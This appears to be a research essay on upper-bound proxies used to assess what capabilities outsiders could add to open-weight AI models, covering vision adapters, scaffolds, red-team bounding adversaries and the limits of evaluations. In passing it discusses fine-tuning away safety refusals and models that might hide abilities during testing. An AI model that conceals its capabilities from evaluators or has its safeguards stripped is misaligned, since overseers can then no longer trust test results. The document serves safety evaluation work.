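# Upper-Bound Proxies for Capabilities That Others May Add to Released AI Models

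## What can be added to a released model, and what an upper-bound test is

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download in the form of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. People can then run the model on their own computers, train it further and connect it to other software without the developer's permission or help. Some of them add abilities that the model lacked at release. These added abilities are called retrofits.

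Before a model's release, its developer or an outside assessor may want to know how dangerous it could become once other people add capabilities to it. They cannot test additions that do not exist yet, but they can test another configuration that should score at least as high as the model would with any such addition, and treat that score as a ceiling. This configuration is called an upper-bound proxy.

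This testing has to happen before release because nobody can recall published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own computers. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025. When the paper was written, users of the hosting site Hugging Face were downloading that model more than three million times a month. Taking down the download page would slow its spread, but every existing copy would still work. This matters because open models are close to the frontier. They trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, according to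 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

### Three families of retrofit

To add vision, a modifier usually trains a small network, called an adapter or projector, that turns an image encoder's output into inputs the language model can process as if they were words. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, did this for GLM-5.2, an open, text-only model with 743 billion parameters (weights). They took an image encoder of about 400 million parameters from a different model, Kimi K2.6, and trained an adapter of 50 million parameters to connect it to GLM-5.2. They left the encoder and the language model unchanged. The adapter is less than 0.01% of the size of the language model.

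The modifier can also extend a model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A model performs poorly at positions beyond those it was trained on. The modifier therefore rescales the numerical signals that mark each token's position, so that those in a long text fall within the range used in training, and then trains the model briefly on long documents. With the method in *YaRN* (2023), 400 training steps were enough to double the window of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, from 4,096 tokens to 8,192.

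Tools and scaffolds may require no change to the model's weights. A scaffold is software around a model that passes its output to a web browser or a command line, feeds the results back, and lets the model keep notes, retry, or call other models. A modifier can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to use the tools better. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed improvements of this sort and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost under 1 percent of the original training cost. Different techniques helped on different benchmarks, so multiplying the factors together would be a mistake. The low cost is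 important because it lets people who could never have trained the model improve it substantially.

Removing a model's trained refusals adds no ability, but an assessor of open weights has to assume that someone will do it. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

### Why an ordinary test gives only a lower bound

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm, such as making a known pathogen or breaking into a network. Testing the harmful task itself is often too dangerous, so evaluators use proxy tasks, which are harmless or simplified but require similar skills. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a typical proxy task with 108 questions. Each question presents a common laboratory protocol with a serious error,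 describes what went wrong at the bench, and asks for the fix. Nineteen scientists with doctorates answered the same questions, and their median score was 42 percent. The evaluator compares the model's score with a human baseline like this one, or with a threshold the developer set in advance.

Passing a test shows that a model has the skill, but failing can have causes other than lack of ability. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, separates "spurious" bottlenecks, which are easy to fix and reflect no real limit on capability, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. Apollo Research, another evaluation group, calls the resulting problem the "evals gap". As *Frontier Lag* (2026) summarises it, models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed once testers work harder to draw the ability out, which is called elicitation. Refusals can hide an ability completely.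 *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case, in which gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. It passed the human expert baseline after OpenAI's researchers trained it to stop refusing and to be more skilled at biology.

A little notation makes the relation exact. Write $S(r)$ for the score that the model reaches with retrofit $r$, where $r$ may be a combination of several, and $S(0)$ for its score as released. Let $R(B,t)$ be the set of retrofits that someone with resources $B$ could build by date $t$. The assessor wants to know the highest score in that set,

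$$C(B,t) = \max_{r \in R(B,t)} S(r).$$

Others can always leave the model unchanged, so $S(0) \le C(B,t)$, and the released model's score on an ordinary test is a lower bound on what others can make it do. A stand-in's score $U$ is an upper bound if $U \ge C(B,t)$. The difference $U - C(B,t)$ is the overshoot. If it is negative, some feasible retrofit would outscore the stand-in, and the test has falsely reassured the assessor.

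Most published assessments of open models contain only something like $S(0)$. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models included no tests of tampered models. The only model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release was gpt-oss.

### Four stand-ins

A sibling model comes from the same family or base as the released model, but its developer trained it to have the ability the released model lacks. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 language models accept only text, but Alibaba has also trained Qwen3-VL, a vision-language line in the same family. An assessor can test Qwen3-VL on image questions and treat its score as an upper bound on how well Qwen3 would do if outsiders later added vision to it.

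An oracle tool is a simulated tool that always returns the right output. For example, the assessor might paste the crucial paper into the prompt, since a real search engine might miss it. Casper and colleagues describe a similar 2025 experiment by O'Brien and others. The model knew almost nothing about biological threats, but it could answer questions about them when the researchers supplied a text containing the answer.

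Another stand-in is a scaffold, the software surrounding the model, that gives the model more help than later modifiers are likely to provide. For a hacking exercise, it might include a command line, a notebook, a second copy of the model to criticise the first one's plans, and a hundred attempts, of which one success counts as a pass. Most of these techniques are familiar. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists tool access, picking the best of many answers, and having several instances of a model debate each other among the institute's ordinary techniques.

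Expert-assisted elicitation adds the skill of specialists, who write the prompts, build the training data or steer the model past its mistakes. The resulting score is then treated as an upper limit on what people who know less could get from the model. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would probably have, and that this helps them estimate the "upper bound" on how much the model could help novices.

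The terminology is not settled. Wallace and colleagues use "upper-bound proxy" for a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals, which represented everything an attacker might extract from o3 by trickery. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, uses "proxy model" to mean a deployed model of *similar* capability that helps a developer forecast what a new model will do. An upper-bound proxy has to perform at least as well as whatever it stands in for.

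### Why not simply build the retrofit?

An assessor who worries about added vision could train an adapter and test the result. This improves on testing the bare model, but the score of one retrofit, $S(r_1)$, is again a lower bound on $C$, and it usually falls short of $C$ because the first attempt is rarely the best one.

The vision work on GLM-5.2 shows how much results can vary between attempts to add a capability. The first stage of training taught the adapter from examples in which the model answered immediately, and the model stopped reasoning before it answered, which Lee and colleagues had not anticipated. A second stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems shown as images, restored the reasoning. An assessor who stopped after the first stage would have tested a weakened system, perhaps without knowing it. Even the finished adapter could be improved substantially. Further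 training on 1,000 examples of matching points between two pictures raised its score on a test of that task from 26.2 to 56.4 percent, with no change to the language model.

The assessor's training method may also be wrong for the model. The forum post *When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives the example of a model that could do better at a task by using some inhuman strategy than by imitating human demonstrations. Fine-tuning that model on demonstrations would understate its capability, however carefully the assessor did it.

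Methods also improve after a model's release, even though its weights stay the same. The older way of extending Llama 2 7B to 8,192 tokens took 1,000 training steps. YaRN got practically the same result in 400 (3.35 against 3.34 on a standard measure of how well the model predicts long documents, where lower is better). In this comparison, the newer method did not raise the model's capability, but it reduced the training needed, so more people can get the same result. In a companion report on the effect of such improvements, METR (2024) recommends that evaluators add a safety margin for later enhancements, including those by "malicious or reckless external actors" who get hold of the weights, which anyone can do when the weights are open.

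A stand-in lets an assessor measure that margin instead of guessing it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests something close to this for red teams, the testers who play the attacker. If a red team has less time or fewer resources than a real attacker would, the developer can compensate by making its task easier, for instance by granting extra access to the model or dividing a complex task into pieces. An oracle tool applies the same idea to retrieval. The assessor cannot build the best search tool of the next three years, so they give the model the document directly.

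### The retrofit budget

The retrofit budget $B$ is the money, computing power, data and skill that the assessor assumes the modifiers have. Comparing two actors shows how much depends on it.

A hobbyist has one graphics card, perhaps a few hundred dollars, and whatever data is public. This may be enough to fine-tune a small model. OpenAI says the smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, and Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The adapter for GLM-5.2 is tiny, but every step of its training runs the entire 743-billion-parameter model, and no hobbyist has the hardware for that. If someone else trains and publishes the adapter, however, the hobbyist can use it, so the date $t$ should be stated with the budget. An earlier draft of the American guideline, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse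 Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), recommends that developers state the period over which a red-team result should hold, and assume that an attacker will have any relevant information that becomes public in that time.

The other case is a well-funded laboratory. In their tests of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the ability to train a model of that level from scratch. The last assumption is a strong one. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which at an assumed two dollars an hour comes to $4.2 million, itself a seven-figure sum. Failed runs, staff and data would add to the cost, but this adversary seems to be held back by a lack of expertise at least as much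 as a lack of money.

The budget needs some limit. With an unlimited budget, $R(B,t)$ would include replacing every weight, and the ceiling would be the score of the best model anyone could train, whatever the developer had released. With no budget, the ceiling drops to about what the ordinary test shows. Suppose a stand-in scores 60, a hobbyist's best retrofit would score 50, and a laboratory's would score 70. Then 60 is an upper bound for the hobbyist but too low for the laboratory, so an upper bound is meaningful only with a stated budget. Regulators have begun to ask for part of this. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring signatories to use elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors.

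A useful stand-in scores at least as high as the retrofits, but not much higher. A perfect score on every test would never be too low, but it would rule out every release. Theory can give conditions under which a stand-in must not fall below the retrofits, but whether real models meet those conditions is an empirical question. The evidence for each stand-in therefore has to show, for a stated budget, whether it scored at least as high as the retrofits that people later built, and by how much it overshot.

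## When a stand-in gives a true upper bound

An assessor cannot check directly at release that $U \ge C(B,t)$, because $C(B,t)$ is the best score among retrofits that nobody has built yet. The assessor can look for conditions that would guarantee this bound, and check those instead.

Suppose the score depends on two things. Call the quality of the added ability $a$, and the quality of everything else the task needs, such as knowledge and reasoning, $b$, so that $S = f(a,b)$. A retrofit $r$ produces a system with qualities $a_r$ and $b_r$, and the stand-in has $a_U$ and $b_U$. If

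$$a_U \ge a_r \quad\text{and}\quad b_U \ge b_r \quad\text{for every } r \in R(B,t),$$

and if $f$ never falls when $a$ or $b$ rises, then $f(a_U,b_U) \ge f(a_r,b_r)$ for every feasible retrofit, including the best one. The stand-in's true ability is then at least $C(B,t)$. The assessor still has to measure that ability, and usually does so on a harmless proxy task, which adds two more requirements. Altogether there are five:

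1. The stand-in is at least as good as the released model at everything else the task needs.
2. Its added ability is at least as good as any feasible retrofit's.
3. A better component never lowers the score of the whole system.
4. The assessor has drawn out the stand-in's full ability.
5. The proxy task covers the harm.

The requirement about "everything else" is met automatically when the stand-in is the released model itself, helped by an oracle tool, a generous scaffold or experts. A sibling is a different model, so evaluators have to check that it meets the requirement. Comparing the stand-in with the model as released may not be enough, because modifiers who add vision may also fine-tune the model's reasoning. The stand-in then has to be as good as the fine-tuned version.

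Full elicitation is more than the inequality strictly needs. If the measured score falls short of the stand-in's true ability by $e$, then $U = f(a_U,b_U) - e$, and the bound survives as long as

$$e \le f(a_U,b_U) - C(B,t).$$

The right-hand side is the stand-in's lead over the best retrofit. The testing can be fairly sloppy if this lead is large, but it must be almost free of error if the lead is small.

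Using a stand-in does not improve the proxy task itself. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk (for example, how many backdoors a model inserts into a company's code each month), builds a proxy task, elicits the model's ability on it, and extrapolates from the score to the risk. Stand-ins belong to the elicitation step, and the extrapolation can fail even if elicitation is perfect. Kaur (2026) gives the extreme case in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model does harm only on a kind of input that is rare in the test but common in use, a test that finds no harm puts no limit on harm in use unless some assumption links the two.

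### An example with invented numbers

In a made-up example, a model must read an image and then reason about it. A retrofit lets the released model read 85 percent of images correctly, and given a correct reading, the model would solve 80 percent of the problems. The assessor can choose between two stand-ins: a sibling model with better vision but weaker reasoning, and the released model with a perfect written description of each image.

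| System (invented figures) | Reads correctly | Reasons correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model with added vision | 85% | 80% | 0.68 |
| Sibling model | 95% | 65% | 0.62 |
| Released model with a perfect description | 100% | 80% | 0.80 |

The sibling has better vision than the retrofit but scores 0.06 lower, so an assessor who relied on it would be falsely reassured. Even with perfect vision, the sibling would score only 0.65, still below the retrofit. To match the retrofit, it would need to reason correctly about 72 percent of the time. A stand-in can fall short on one requirement and still give a valid upper bound. If the sibling reasoned correctly 75 percent of the time, it would reason worse than the released model but score 0.71, more than the retrofit. Experiments would need to test whether training on images weakens a model's reasoning.

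The perfect description gives a valid bound with an overshoot of 0.12. The bound holds for any retrofit that leaves the model's reasoning unchanged, however good the added vision is. If the people modifying the model also fine-tuned its reasoning to 95 percent, their system would score 0.81 and the bound would fail.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to misread the images in problems it would reason through badly. That is doubtful, since a cluttered diagram may well come with a harder problem. The retrofit scores 0.80 if the failures coincide as often as possible and 0.65 if they coincide as rarely as possible, while the sibling's score can range only from 0.60 to 0.65. So however often the failures coincide, the sibling can at best tie with the retrofit, and the perfect description never scores lower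 than the retrofit.

Independence matters more if the assessor multiplies the sibling's reading rate by the released model's reasoning rate to get a tighter bound of $0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.76$. A retrofit whose reading and reasoning failures coincide could score 0.80, which would make the tighter bound false.

The table also assumes that the model fails whenever it misreads the image. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it would sometimes guess right, which raises the retrofit's score to 0.72 and the sibling's to 0.63. If the model succeeds on a fraction $g$ of misread images, the retrofit scores $0.68 + 0.15g$. This exceeds 0.80 only if $g$ is above 0.80, which would mean the model does better with wrong readings than with right ones.

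### When a better part makes the whole worse

Researchers have measured something like this in systems made of several models. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a program that captions photographs. One component lists the objects and activities in the picture, a second writes candidate captions from that list without access to the picture, and a third chooses among them. The researchers paid crowd workers to correct the components' outputs on 1,000 images, and other workers to judge the captions.

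The workers found 57.8 percent of the original captions satisfactory. Correcting the lists of objects raised this to 69.1 percent, but correcting the lists of activities lowered it to 57.1 percent. A drop that small could be chance, but individual failures show more clearly that a correction can make a caption worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the program wrote a worse caption from the corrected list than from the faulty one, because its language component rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and put a person in the caption instead. Correcting every component raised the share of satisfactory captions to 86.9 percent.

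*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports larger drops in a system like one a self-driving car might use, where one model estimates distances and others use the estimates to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the distance model with one that had a lower average error and retrained the detectors. One car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75, and the matching pedestrian detector's fell from 34.42 to 27.64. The new distance model was more accurate close up but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. Given the true distances, the same two detectors scored 68.06 and 55.19.

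An added ability can therefore be better on average but worse at what the task needs, and a sibling's vision could have that flaw. A perfect input is safer, and it beat both imperfect versions by a wide margin in every comparison that Wu and colleagues ran. It can still fail as an upper bound, because errors sometimes cancel. Wu and colleagues construct a case in which two models make opposite mistakes and a third uses the pattern to get everything right, so correcting only one of the first two makes the whole system worse. These systems were all chains of narrow components, and a modern language model can probably make better use of a correct description than a 2016 caption-writing model could. An assessor can check for this problem by making the input slightly worse and seeing whether the score goes up.

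### A red team in the attacker's place

The retrofit budget includes people as well as software, and a stand-in has to match them too. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* calls this human-bounding elicitation. A red team takes the place of the people who might misuse the model, and tries to get dangerous performance out of it by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. The team is a "bounding adversary" if it is at least as dangerous as the people it replaces. (The post treats models that hide their abilities during testing as a separate problem, with its own methods.)

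Whether the bound holds then depends on how the red team's labour and skill compare with those of the people who might misuse the model. The post gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors cannot get the model to do something dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either.

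The assessor needs a description of the attacker to make this comparison, but developers' descriptions often lack detail. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers. The company Magic gave one of the most specific descriptions, a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and some did not describe an attacker. Zhang proposes that developers state six things about the attacker before testing: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

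An attacker with more time and money can make more attempts, so Zhang asks whether the test should measure one success in five tries or one in a hundred. Suppose a stand-in fails 520 independent attempts in a row. By Kaur's calculation, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.57 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Someone running an open model on their own hardware could make 1,000 attempts, and at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

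Microsoft's policy says that testers should extrapolate to the resources available to the relevant actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades such policies, gave this part 75 percent and asked for more detail on what those resources are. Even a red team whose resources exactly matched the attackers' would give only an estimate of what attackers could achieve, so for an upper bound the red team should have more resources than they do.

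Open weights make the comparison harder, because attackers can use other people's work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, lists four tiers of actor, from ordinary users who do not modify the weights to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download, just as it can with a vision adapter. The 100 contractors may therefore be far more capable than a lone terrorist, yet produce a weaker retrofit than the best one he can download.

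### Which remedy survives release

The Redwood post accepts that a developer probably cannot find a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community." It offers a partial answer: when the community publishes a better method, the red team can read about it too, and so keep up with terrorists. This works only if the team keeps testing, because a terrorist in 2028 will have methods that were not available to a team that finished in 2026.

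The post suggests that developers either forecast how much the methods will improve, or repeat the tests as methods change and respond if the model becomes dangerous. It adds that the second option depends on the software remaining secure on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model even if a new test reveals the danger. Tse and colleagues say the response then has to come from the wider ecosystem. A late warning still has some value for defenders and for decisions about the next model.

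Developers can allow time for repeated testing by delaying the release of the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged deployment, in which a developer first gives limited access and watches for unexpected uses. In the GLM-5.3 release that Tse and colleagues describe, selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, broader access through Z.AI's servers followed, and the weights came last. Staging gives developers more time to stop the release if they find a bad result, but it cannot cover retrofits that people invent after the weights are out.

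That leaves forecasting, which is a weak tool. A common plan is to watch for milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that the milder abilities are not guaranteed to appear first, and that even a modest advance in elicitation could bring out both at once. They are writing mainly about future models, but the problem also applies when the model stays the same and others retrofit it later.

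When an oracle tool gives the model the correct document, the assessor does not have to forecast improvements in search, because no later search tool can find a better one. A red team's lead in labour and skill, by contrast, shrinks as public methods improve. Even with an oracle, the assessor still has to forecast improvements in everything other than search, such as fine-tuning for better reasoning, and allow a safety margin for them.

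### The argument that tests give only lower bounds

Some researchers deny that any test of a model's behaviour can give an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to know whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. In their main example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows (a common type of software flaw) in a test. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

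Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a version of this claim. The proof describes the model and its evaluator by which inputs each can tell apart. A model that draws finer distinctions than the evaluator can ignore the extra ones and answer exactly as a weaker model would, so the evaluator cannot detect them from its answers. A model that draws coarser distinctions cannot fake the missing ones, and an evaluator who tries enough inputs will find that they are missing. Passing therefore establishes a minimum level of capability but not a maximum, however hard the model is tested.

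The theorem is about a model that might be concealing something. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating. Using a stand-in requires the same assumption, because a sibling that deliberately did badly on the test could score below the retrofits, and the assessor might have no way to tell. Mahran's framework also shows why a released model's failures reveal so little about its retrofits. A text-only model cannot tell two photographs apart, but adding a vision adapter makes it a different system that can.

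Defenders of upper bounds reply that, for misuse, the assessor needs to know only what people can get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could establish this in principle if they were reliably better than attackers at drawing out a model's capabilities. One way to give testers that advantage is to provide something attackers lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model or a version of it without safety training.

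Some evidence suggests that giving testers an advantage over attackers works. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) borrow the engineering principle of testing a structure under loads at least as extreme as those it will face. They found that testers who could alter a model's weights generally drew out more suppressed ability than attackers who could only write prompts. The testers' results therefore gave a conservative estimate of what those attackers could draw out.

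Publishing the weights gives everyone these advantages, so attackers are, as Barnett and Thiergart say, on essentially the same footing as the evaluators. A simulated attack, like a trial retrofit, gives only a lower bound, although Tse and colleagues describe simulated tampering as giving "tighter upper bounds." Testers of an open model need an advantage that attackers don't get with the weights, and the best argument for stand-ins is that they can provide one. A sibling has had training on images that modifiers may be unable to afford, an oracle tool is more reliable than any real one, and experts know things that most attackers do not.

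So the objection is correct about any score of the released model alone. A stand-in's score can still be a true upper bound if its lead over the released model is larger than the capability the testers failed to draw out. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, one new scaffold added 66 percentage points, so a stand-in tested with the old scaffold would have needed a lead of at least that much.

### Bounds that are too high

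Giving the stand-in more help makes it less likely to score below a real retrofit but more likely to block a harmless release. In the invented example, suppose the developer will not publish a model that any retrofit could bring to 0.75. The best retrofit scores 0.68, so publication would be acceptable, but the developer holds the model back because the perfect description scores 0.80. Although that score is a true upper bound, it leads to the wrong decision. People lose the benefits of an open model, such as studying its internals or running it on private data without sending that data to a company.

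Kaur gives a way to measure how informative a test is, which also works for stand-ins. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the stand-in crosses the danger threshold when some feasible retrofit would cross it, and $q_0$ the chance that it crosses when none would. A score below the threshold multiplies the odds of danger by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, a pass divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If both are 0.9, the ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged, because safe and dangerous models fail the test equally often.

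A valid upper bound has $q_1 = 1$, since the stand-in crosses the threshold whenever a retrofit would. A pass is therefore conclusive. An alarm is much less informative because it multiplies the odds of danger by only $1/q_0$, where $q_0$ is the share of harmless models that also set it off. If that share is half, the odds double. If it is nine in ten, they rise by only about 11 percent.

In practice no stand-in is certain to be valid, and the acceptable failure rate depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and that the assessor starts with even odds that the model is dangerous. By Kaur's rule, a pass must then cut those odds a hundredfold. A stand-in that blocks half of all harmless models must catch 99.5 percent of the dangerous ones. One that blocks 90 percent of harmless models must catch 99.9 percent,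 because fewer harmless models pass and each dangerous model that gets through is a larger share of the passes.

When a stand-in scores above the threshold, the assessor can try to narrow the range of possible scores by building a plausible retrofit. If the retrofit also crosses the threshold, that confirms the danger. If it scores 0.60, the best retrofit would score between 0.60 and 0.80. The assessor can then try to raise the lower bound by improving the retrofit, or reduce the upper bound by replacing the perfect description with the best one that the stated budget could produce.

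Another option is to compare the model with those already available, which Wallace et al. and Tse et al. both recommend for open releases. But the gap between two models' upper bounds does not limit the gap between what people could actually achieve with them. If an older open model scores 0.79 with perfect descriptions and a new one scores 0.80, the best real retrofit might still score 0.50 on the older model and 0.75 on the new one.

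## Natively multimodal models as stand-ins for added vision

The obvious stand-in for a text-only model that others may later give vision is a model from the same family that already processes images. The evidence so far suggests that such models usually handle images better than text-only models that had vision added later. It is less certain that they match the released model in knowledge and reasoning. On one virology test, a plausible stand-in scored below the text-only model it would represent.

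### How a text-only model gets vision

A model with added vision has three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The adapter converts each of these vectors into one of the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the words of the question as a single sequence and writes an answer. For an image $x$ and a question $q$, the probability of an answer $a$ is

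$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\big),$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the adapter, $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ the vectors for the question's words, and $f$ the language model.

To train the adapter, the modifier gives the system an image, a question and the right answer, and measures how low a probability the system gave that answer. The training software traces this error back through the language model and adjusts the adapter slightly to reduce it. The encoder and the language model stay frozen, meaning their weights do not change, so this kind of retrofit does not change the model's answers to text-only questions.

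Native training also changes the language model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI first trained an image encoder on about a trillion tokens, using captions and other text about pictures, and then briefly trained an adapter. After that, Moonshot trained the encoder and the language model together on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Every weight in the language model could adapt to images, so the model's text ability could improve or worsen.

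### What a small adapter achieved

The vision adapter for GLM-5.2 is the largest published test of the cheap way to add vision to a language model. Lee and colleagues started from the adapter that Moonshot had trained for the same encoder, rather than from random numbers. They calculated a linear map from Kimi's word vectors to GLM-5.2's, which takes minutes on one graphics card. The match was only rough, and they improved it with training. Even so, a company that publishes a natively multimodal model also gives others an encoder and a starting adapter for their text-only models.

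In the first stage of training, Lee and colleagues used 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public sources. A newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, wrote the questions and answers. The reinforcement learning stage used 16,384 competition mathematics problems, each turned into an image. The written prompt only asked the model to solve the problem in the image, so the model had to read the image to earn the reward for a correct answer.

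They then tested the system with and without the images. This control is needed because a strong language model can answer many "visual" questions from the wording alone. MMMU consists of questions with images from many academic subjects, MMMU-Pro is a harder version, and BLINK tests perception, such as judging which of two marked points is closer to the camera. The table also includes scores for Kimi K2.5, a natively multimodal model. The BLINK figures for GLM-5.2 pool its results on single-image and multi-image tasks.

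| Test | GLM-5.2, no image | GLM-5.2 with adapter | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 63.6% | 71.4% | 84.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 42.3% | 56.8% | 78.5% |
| BLINK | 39.4% | 44.3% | 78.9% |

The adapter added 14.5 points on MMMU-Pro and helped most where the picture held information that the question did not repeat. In accounting, for instance, the score on MMMU rose from 36.7 to 56.7 percent. But the native model, Kimi K2.5, still scores far higher, and its lead is largest on BLINK, the test that depends most on looking at the image. On MMMU-Pro, the adapter closed about 40 percent of the gap between GLM-5.2's score without images and Kimi K2.5's score, compared with about 12 percent on BLINK.

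The weakness on BLINK was mostly in tasks with several images, where the adapter raised the score only from 37.8 to 39.6 percent. In 44.5 percent of these cases, the model never produced an answer that the scoring program could read, compared with 1.7 percent when it had no images. Lee and colleagues had trained the adapter only on single images. The same general method gave Nemotron-3-Ultra, another large text model, a gain of 8.8 points on the multi-image tasks, so the weak result is partly specific to GLM-5.2.

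### What the gap to Kimi K2.6 can show

The encoder came from Kimi K2.6, the successor to K2.5. K2.6 scores 79.4 percent on MMMU-Pro according to its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*, which is 22.6 points above GLM-5.2 with the adapter. Using K2.6 as the stand-in for this retrofit would therefore have given a valid but loose upper bound on this test.

The cause of the gap is harder to identify. Both systems use the same encoder, so the encoder alone can't explain it. The native model had far more training on images, but it also has a different language model, and nobody has published the native model's score on the same questions without the images. The test settings also differed, since Moonshot averaged three runs and allowed up to 98,304 tokens per answer, while Lee and colleagues ran the test once and allowed up to 131,072.

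Lee and colleagues repeated the recipe on a newer language model, GLM-5.3, and closed part of the gap without changing the method. GLM-5.3 scored 62.9 percent with images and 41.9 percent without. Its score without images was almost the same as GLM-5.2's, but its score with images was six points higher, though some of that difference may come from slightly different settings in the two runs. The score without images therefore did not predict how well the model would do once vision was added.

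Kimi K2.6's score of 79.4 percent on MMMU-Pro also counts against one of the study's conclusions. Lee and colleagues inferred that the limit lay in the task and not in the language model because the two adapted models, GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, scored 56.8 and 56.9 percent. It seems more likely that these two models shared a limit because they had the same encoder and similar training.

Their examination of GLM-5.2's internals fits this explanation. In a picture of a dog on grass, the adapter's output vectors already separated the dog from the background almost perfectly, and the language model's 78 layers added very little to that separation. If this holds for other images, the quality of the encoder and adapter determines much of what the retrofitted model can recognize, and both are small enough for outsiders to replace.

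Targeted training on 1,000 examples raised the score for matching points between two pictures by 30 percentage points, and it also improved other tasks. Scores rose from 57.8 to 84.4 percent for judging which of two pictures looks more like a third, and from 53.8 to 76.9 percent for matching artistic styles, but by only six percentage points for jigsaw puzzles. All of these tasks involve more than one image, which was the retrofit's weakest area. Lee and colleagues scored this experiment differently, by merging the images into one picture and checking which answer the model assigned the highest probability, so the results are not directly comparable with the table. The before-and-after differences are still sound because both scores in each pair used the same method.

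A sibling's lead on a broad test may therefore not hold on a narrow one. Someone who wants a model to read photographs of cell cultures can train an adapter on such photographs. A general-purpose sibling without that training might do worse on them, even if it scores 20 points higher on MMMU-Pro.

Comparing native and added vision within one model family would remove some of the doubt that comes from comparing different language models, but the published figures do not quite allow this. Lee and colleagues also added vision to four Qwen3 models, and the best, with 14 billion parameters, scored 45.3 percent on MMMU-Pro. *Kimi K2.5* reports 69.3 percent for the native Qwen3-VL. The native model again leads by a large margin, but this version has 235 billion parameters, more than 16 times as many.

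### Does it matter when training introduces the images?

A native model usually sees images earlier in its training than a retrofitted one. Researchers call this early fusion. In late fusion, the developer trains the model on text first and adds images afterwards. If early fusion produced better vision from the same data, a native sibling would have an advantage that a retrofit's developer could not easily overcome by spending more. If late fusion produced better vision, a well-funded retrofit might overtake the sibling.

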